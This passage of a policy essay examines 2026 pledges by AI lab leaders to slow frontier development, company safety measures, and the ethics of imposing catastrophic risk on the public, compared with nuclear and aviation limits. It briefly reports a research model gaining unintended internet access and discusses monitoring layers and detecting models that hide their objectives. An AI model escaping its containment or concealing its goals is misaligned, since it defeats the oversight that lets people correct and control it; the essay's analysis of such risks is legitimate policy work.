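The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, who have a great deal of influence over what their companies train next. They asked for someone to make it possible for them to slow down, but signing didn't oblige them to slow down in the meantime. Jacob Coxon also signed while he worked at Anthropic, and resigned six weeks later.

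### September 2026

By then, OpenAI had begun to slow some of its work. In August it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). It also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error.

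On September 11, Altman told Fortune that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) also reported Altman's view that OpenAI couldn't "push much further on capabilities" without progress on monitoring its models and aligning them with human values.

Altman has said that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe would be too high, but he has never said how likely he thinks catastrophe is. The commitment would be very useful if he completed it with his own estimate. If he thinks the risk is 3 percent, he can build without contradicting himself. If he agrees with Amodei's 25 percent, he is helping to run a risk that he calls unacceptable, and he has to argue that the risk would be no lower without OpenAI. He also didn't specify whether the 10 percent applied to one model, to his company or to the whole industry.

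Amodei published his call to slow down the next day. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, roughly like an employee's.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

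Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. This is a sensible first step because they would make any later promise about pace easier to check, but a company can admit evaluators without slowing down.

Altman and Musk agreed within hours. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed as well. In February Karnofsky had thought it implausible that the rest of the industry would match a slowdown by Anthropic, but now the best-known figures at its main rivals said they wanted to slow down. Only Altman added a promise, which was to let in evaluators too.

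Eight days after the essay, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI described the episode in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. By then it had also cut its frontier training off from the live internet.

The pause shows that a leading lab can stop for eleven days without waiting for its rivals and remain a leading lab. But OpenAI was responding to an accident. It hadn't announced in advance that it would stop after such an event, and it decided for itself when to start again.

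Altman had hinted to Fortune that the companies would soon agree on a joint plan. The agreement came on September 29, when Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outsider check it again, and have a board committee oversee everyone.

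These are worthwhile precautions, and the third layer extends a version of Amodei's first step to companies that hadn't promised it. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may build, and the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the accord only "a start". That same day, Altman presented a large set of new OpenAI products designed to make AI more capable and independent.

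### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei's second essay, on November 30, set out five principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The table compares the principles with Anthropic's practices, using accounts from Parekh, Johnson (2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*) and Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

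| What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally | Publishes Risk Reports that also cover unreleased models |
| Testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block training and releases | Has outsiders test its models, but makes the final decision itself |
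| Evaluators with roughly an employee's access | Has evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones | Will try a 14-day wait |
| No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching safety and security | Has delayed one training run and paused some releases |

Several news reports conflated the last two measures. Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model, which doesn't exist yet, from November to January at the earliest. Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models because the filters that catch misuse weren't good enough. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing models stayed on sale.

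Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, mainly from the teams that make its models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. This may matter more than the delay. A company could postpone a training run just to look careful and keep everyone working on the next one, but staff who have moved to security are no longer making the models more capable.

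The fifth principle is similar to the promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in February. Under both, a company would hold back a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Amodei now wants the government to impose this on every frontier lab, which makes sense if he thinks it is a good rule that no company can realistically follow alone.

Even with a law, officials would have to decide what to do about models in the grey zone, which nobody can show to be safe or dangerous. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still rather give the power to the government than trust the companies. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei is open to that, but favors blocking unsafe models because it rewards companies for making them safer.

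### Whether anything slowed down

Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei considers the six-week delay "substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a substantial sacrifice of Anthropic's lead, but it provides only about a ninth of the one extra year for safety work that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days because the rest of the company's research continues in the meantime.

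He is more impressed by the 14-day wait. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. But Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, so it may not keep them up. The wait is also less than a quarter as long as the shortest one he wants the law to require.

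Progress had been speeding up before these steps. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine its internal data and interview staff, and in November they estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes six months. Even a six-week halt to all of Anthropic's research would have offset less than a quarter of the six months saved.

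Releases didn't stop in the fall either. On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on the research group Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks and scored above the earlier trend. Eight days later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Most of the work on both models was probably done before the September essay, so their release is weak evidence that the leaders ignored their own advice. Any real slowdown would appear in the models of 2027.

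The GPT-6.2 release is harder to reconcile with Altman's statement two months earlier about not pushing much further without more progress on safety. He could reply that OpenAI made that progress when it tightened its controls after the September pause. But he had never said how much progress would be enough, so nobody can tell whether the company met his condition.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, according to Ortutay. The rise may have had other causes, including rumors that the company had found a way to break encryption. Still, it is a counterexample to any chief executive's claim that shareholders would never forgive a short delay.

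By early December, Anthropic had let in evaluators, moved staff and postponed a training run, and OpenAI had briefly stopped training its most capable models. All of this was voluntary. The leaders had no agreement on pace with one another or with China, and no American law required one. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says the best chance of such a law is the new Democratic Congress that takes over in January, though it may face a chilly response from the White House.

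### "We would stop"

Amodei promised in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, the broadest such promise still in effect.

It is hard to imagine what evidence could prove alignment impossible. Researchers have no theory that could show this, and any particular failure could mean that they need a better method or more time. People who have devoted their careers to a problem also don't often conclude that it has no solution. In 2023 the company promised to wait unless it had adequate safeguards, but it now promises to stop only if it gives up hope of ever having them.

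Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify his strategy. If so, deciding to stop would also mean admitting that his company's whole plan was mistaken. That would make it hard for him to judge the evidence well, which is a reason to set the conditions for stopping in advance, as climbers do when they choose a turnaround time at camp.

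The promise is also hard to reconcile with his other arguments. He thinks that if Anthropic stopped, others would build the technology nearly as fast. If he stopped believing AI could be made safe and they carried on, Anthropic could still warn people and study the danger, so staying in the race might seem as sensible as it does now. He hasn't explained why losing hope would change his decision when a 25 percent chance of catastrophe doesn't. He could reasonably say that the company would no longer have any safe methods to pass on, or that he wouldn't want to take part in a disaster he couldn't prevent.

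He may still be sincere. Anthropic has made sacrifices for safety, and it would be strange if its founders intended to continue after becoming certain of disaster. But his promise doesn't cover the difficult cases, which come long before certainty, because even someone who expects disaster can think that safety is possible.

A more useful promise would specify what evidence is required, who judges it and what the company will do in response. Anthropic could promise, for example, not to train a more capable model until its embedded evaluators confirm that they can detect when the current one is hiding its objectives. Karnofsky would object that this rule might turn out to be a bad one, and he could be right. Anthropic could limit the damage by making the promise for one model at a time.

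Amodei says he will extend the six-week training delay if he isn't satisfied with Anthropic's progress on safety and security by January, but he hasn't said what would satisfy him. If training begins on schedule, outsiders will need the evaluators to tell them whether Anthropic met a standard or only waited six weeks.

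## Imposing the risk on people who did not choose it

A lab could keep every safety promise it has made and still act wrongly, because almost nobody it endangers has agreed to the risk. Most of the world's 8 billion people don't work for a frontier lab, own shares in one or vote in a country that has one. A man who thinks the ice on a lake has a 25 percent chance of breaking can decide to walk across it without contradicting himself, but that doesn't justify carrying someone else's child across with him.

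### Russian roulette with other people's lives

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the field's standard textbooks, called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). A player of Russian roulette risks his own life, but in Russell's comparison the companies risk everyone's. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17 percent chance of death, almost exactly the middle of Amodei's 2023 range.

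The comparison can be turned into an argument:

1. Building superintelligence in the present way exposes everyone alive to a serious chance of death or some comparable loss.
2. Nearly all of these people have not agreed to this, either themselves or through a government acting for them.
3. It is wrong to expose people to such a chance without their agreement, unless one can justify it to them in some other way.
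4. The labs have no such justification.
5. So the labs act wrongly, and so do the governments that let them.

Russell mainly blames governments. He believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", but that any who did so alone would be overtaken by competitors and ousted by investors.

Anyone who accepts the leaders' own estimates has to accept something like step 1, though Amodei's figure also covers disasters that most people would survive. The step describes what the labs do together, so a single lab can still claim that it makes things better. Step 3 needs its exception because we accept some risks that people never explicitly agreed to. As *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out, every driver exposes other people to a risk of injury, and we consider that reasonable. Whether a risk is reckless depends on how large it is, what the people exposed to it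 get in return, and who decided.

### The risks that societies license

Regulators allow aircraft and nuclear reactors far less than a 10 percent chance of disaster, and they have put numbers on how much less.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. If about 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, that allows an extra risk of 1 in 2 million a year. The commission left an earlier target for core melts out of the 1986 policy, but its staff later proposed the same figure as a subsidiary objective (NRC, 1997). The British limits come from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026),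 and the aviation target comes from *AC 25.1309-1B*, the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for companies seeking to have an airliner certified.

| Regulator | What the target covers | Target |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear regulator | Death caused by a nuclear plant | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| NRC | Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
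| NRC | A large release of radioactive material | Below 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| FAA | Each failure condition that would kill several people | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour, or less |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how a figure like the FAA's one in a billion comes from accident rates. Faults in aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and regulators aimed for less than one. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 different failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per flight hour.

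At that rate, a passenger would have to stay in the air for about 120 years to face a 10 percent chance of a fatal accident caused by the aircraft's systems.

Nuclear safety limits apply per year, while most of the leaders' estimates have no time span. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 1 in 190 a year. That is more than 50 times the level British regulators call unacceptable, and more than 5,000 times the American guideline for a large release of radioactive material. Such a release would be a terrible accident, but nearly everyone in the world would survive it.

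Russell's own comparison is harsher. According to Koch, in *Germansplaining*, Russell suggested that people might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction from AI, about the same as from an asteroid, and said that some chief executives are off by a factor of 10 million. He gets that factor by dividing one in ten by one in 100 million. If his limit is annual, the factor is closer to 500,000. He also said that society accepts a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown, but that is the American figure for a large release, and the figure for core damage is a hundred times higher. The labs would still fail by an enormous margin on any of these versions.

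AI companies mostly don't set limits of this kind. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks with thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that these thresholds are largely qualitative or concern what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is. Altman's remark that a 10 percent risk would be unacceptable is a rare exception, though the nuclear industry would take that for granted.

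### Where the comparison breaks down

The leaders' figures are judgments, whereas engineers can count crashes. Nuclear regulators are partly in the same position as the leaders, since the NRC admitted in 1986 that some of its uncertainty came from a lack of experience with severe accidents. But regulators can at least test pumps and valves and work out how often several would fail together.

The leaders' numbers may therefore be much too high. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller than 10 percent, or 0.1 percent over 20 years, it would be 1 in 20,000 a year. That is just inside the British limit but still 50 times too high to count as broadly acceptable. The risk would also fall on everybody, whereas the British figure is for a single plant.

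Regulators also licensed reactors for years before a 1975 study gave them a method for calculating these probabilities. Until then, they made conservative assumptions and required several independent layers of protection. The FAA likewise uses its numbers to supplement engineering judgment. It also has a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and applying this rule requires no probability estimate. A lab could adopt the same rule. It would have to show that people would survive even if a model's training had given it the wrong goals. Whether a lab can show this is a much better question to argue about than whether the risk is 10 percent or 2 percent.

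Nuclear policy also offers some support for the labs. One of the NRC's goals is that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than other practical ways of generating electricity. Its advisers estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed a limit of 10 deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount. Someone who builds a reactor instead of a coal plant may be making people safer. Anthropic similarly claims that the world is safer with it than without it, but a reactor's owner doesn't get to make that comparison himself.

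### Compton's three in a million

During the Manhattan Project, J. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton whether the heat of an atomic bomb could set off a chain reaction in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air. Compton described the conversation years later to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published his account in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces parts of it. Compton told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. According to Buck, he would have abandoned the project if calculations had put the chance of vaporizing the Earth above about three in a million, but they put it slightly lower.

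There are good reasons to doubt the number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the physicists' report on the question contains no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. In 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Later writers have also misreported it. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

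Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look as if he had gambled with the planet. The story is therefore fair evidence of what one Manhattan Project leader considered tolerable in the middle of a world war, though poor evidence that the project had a limit. A 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times higher than the figure attributed to Compton.

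Compton could have argued that Hitler's Germany would build the bomb anyway, and that a German bomb would carry any risk of igniting the atmosphere that an American one did. By Buck's account, he would have stopped regardless. He also had an advantage that no AI lab leader has, since physicists could settle the question on paper before the first test.

Even Compton's limit of three in a million looks too high to Kent, who multiplies small probabilities by the number of people at risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit allows roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent's paper is about a particle collider at Brookhaven, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists put the chance below 1 in 50 million over ten years and called that safe, although the bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that a limit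 consistent with radiation policy would be about one in a million billion per year. He also wanted society to agree on limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. So far, AI labs have decided for themselves how much risk is too much.

### Three tests for an imposed risk

Imagine two labs. One raises the total risk of extinction by a percentage point, and the other lowers it by a point.

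One test is whether the people exposed can expect to benefit. A lab that lowers the risk easily passes, because it makes nearly everyone safer and may also bring cures. If a lab raises the risk, the effect depends on how long each person would otherwise live. If the danger is close, an extra percentage point of risk shortens the life of a child with 80 years ahead of her by almost ten months on average, but shortens the life of a patient with one year left by less than four days. The patient might gladly accept that for a chance of a cure, while the child could get the same medicine later.

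Passing this test isn't enough, though. Bostrom compared humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, and a surgeon has to ask the patient before operating, even if the odds are good.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon proposed a test that takes each person's objections more seriously. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes an action as permissible under this test if one can justify it to others by principles that no one could reasonably reject. The lab that raises the risk needs a principle like "anyone may add to everybody's chance of dying if he thinks the benefits are worth it". The child's parents could reasonably reject that. But the patient could object to a ban, and if the lab gave him a good chance of a cure, his complaint might be stronger. Scanlon's test compares individual complaints rather than simply adding them up,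 which is a strange way to treat a danger that billions of people share.

People could object to a principle that lets each lab decide for itself whether its work makes them safer, even though hardly anyone could object to a lab that really does make them safer. Every lab might believe that its work does this, and most might be wrong. People would be better protected if labs could build only after someone independent had checked that belief, and a lab that really was careful would lose little by this.

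The last test is consent. Nobody can get the agreement of 8 billion people, and if everyone had a veto, no one could build a dam. In practice, elected governments consent for their citizens. American voters never approved a one-in-a-million chance of a large radioactive release, but they elected the Congress that gave nuclear regulators their authority, and they can vote it out. Congress has not set up a similar regulator for frontier AI. A defender could say that governments have heard the warnings and decided to let the labs continue, as Trump did openly when he rejected a slowdown. That is a kind of authorization, but Americans are only about 4 percent of the people at risk.

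A lab that lowers the risk also lacks consent, but it needs consent less. Someone who sees a neighbor's house on fire doesn't wait for permission to fetch a hose, though he should stop if the neighbor tells him to. Similarly, if governments agreed to prohibit superintelligence and could enforce the ban, the lab could no longer claim that the danger was coming anyway.

Much therefore depends on which of these labs a real lab resembles, and nobody has measured that. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that people who want to build human-level AI should have to show that the risks are manageable, and that skeptics shouldn't have to show the opposite. Russell says the same about losing control of AI. This seems right when one side is creating the danger and has most of the evidence about it. That standard would also require Anthropic to show that it lowers the total risk, which so far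 it has mainly asserted.

### What people have asked for

Both sides are more confident about what the public wants than the evidence justifies. In a 2025 poll of *Live Science* readers, 46 percent, short of a majority, thought AI development should stop because of existential risks, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). Readers of a science website aren't a random sample of any country. The proposal was also very broad, since someone could oppose superintelligence but want to keep today's chatbots. Axios reports that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers before most of them had heard about the risk of extinction, so people who dislike AI aren't necessarily reacting to that risk.

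The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 and signed by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others, is more specific. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). People who sign a petition are no more representative than readers who answer a poll. But the second condition makes public consent a separate requirement, so even a provably safe superintelligence would have to wait until the public wanted it.

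Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went further on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a forthcoming bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Sanders argued that the American people "and people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from his office.

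*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, is weakest in its definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is much broader than the usual meaning, and a court might decide that it includes models already on sale. The bill also sets no condition for lifting the ban, so if safety research succeeded, people who then wanted superintelligence would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law.

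A ban would impose burdens on people too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which favors one, concedes that a ban would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead and could open some paths to authoritarian abuse.

### How the leaders reply

The leaders can point out that they have asked governments to step in. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for binding rules modeled on the FAA's, and says the most powerful systems may later need stricter ones, more like those for nuclear material that could be used in a weapon. This is a serious answer to the complaint that nobody authorized the labs. But he adopts the FAA's procedures without its numerical limit on risk, and the FAA would not certify an aircraft with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Altman's reply is weaker because he later opposed the kind of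 government approval he had asked for in 2023.

Asking for a law doesn't give lab leaders permission to put other people at risk. A factory owner may campaign sincerely for a ban on dumping waste in the river but keep dumping it himself, because his rivals would ruin him if he stopped alone. His waste still pollutes the water that people downstream drink. Karpf adds that an industry shouldn't shape its own regulation even when its leaders mean well.

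In his September essay, Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slower development would leave more time for public debate. Sanders and the signers of the Statement go further and want society to have a say in whether anyone builds the technology.

Amodei also argues that not building AI deprives people of its benefits. Sick people never agreed to a delay, and some would die because of it. He is right that no policy has everyone's consent. But governments already make sick people wait for the sake of safety. By Amodei's own figure, a new drug typically spends seven or eight years getting through the regulatory process. Some dying patients can take an experimental drug before it is approved, because they are the ones who will suffer if it goes wrong. No lab can offer superintelligence on those terms, because a patient who accepted the risk would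 also be imposing it on other people.
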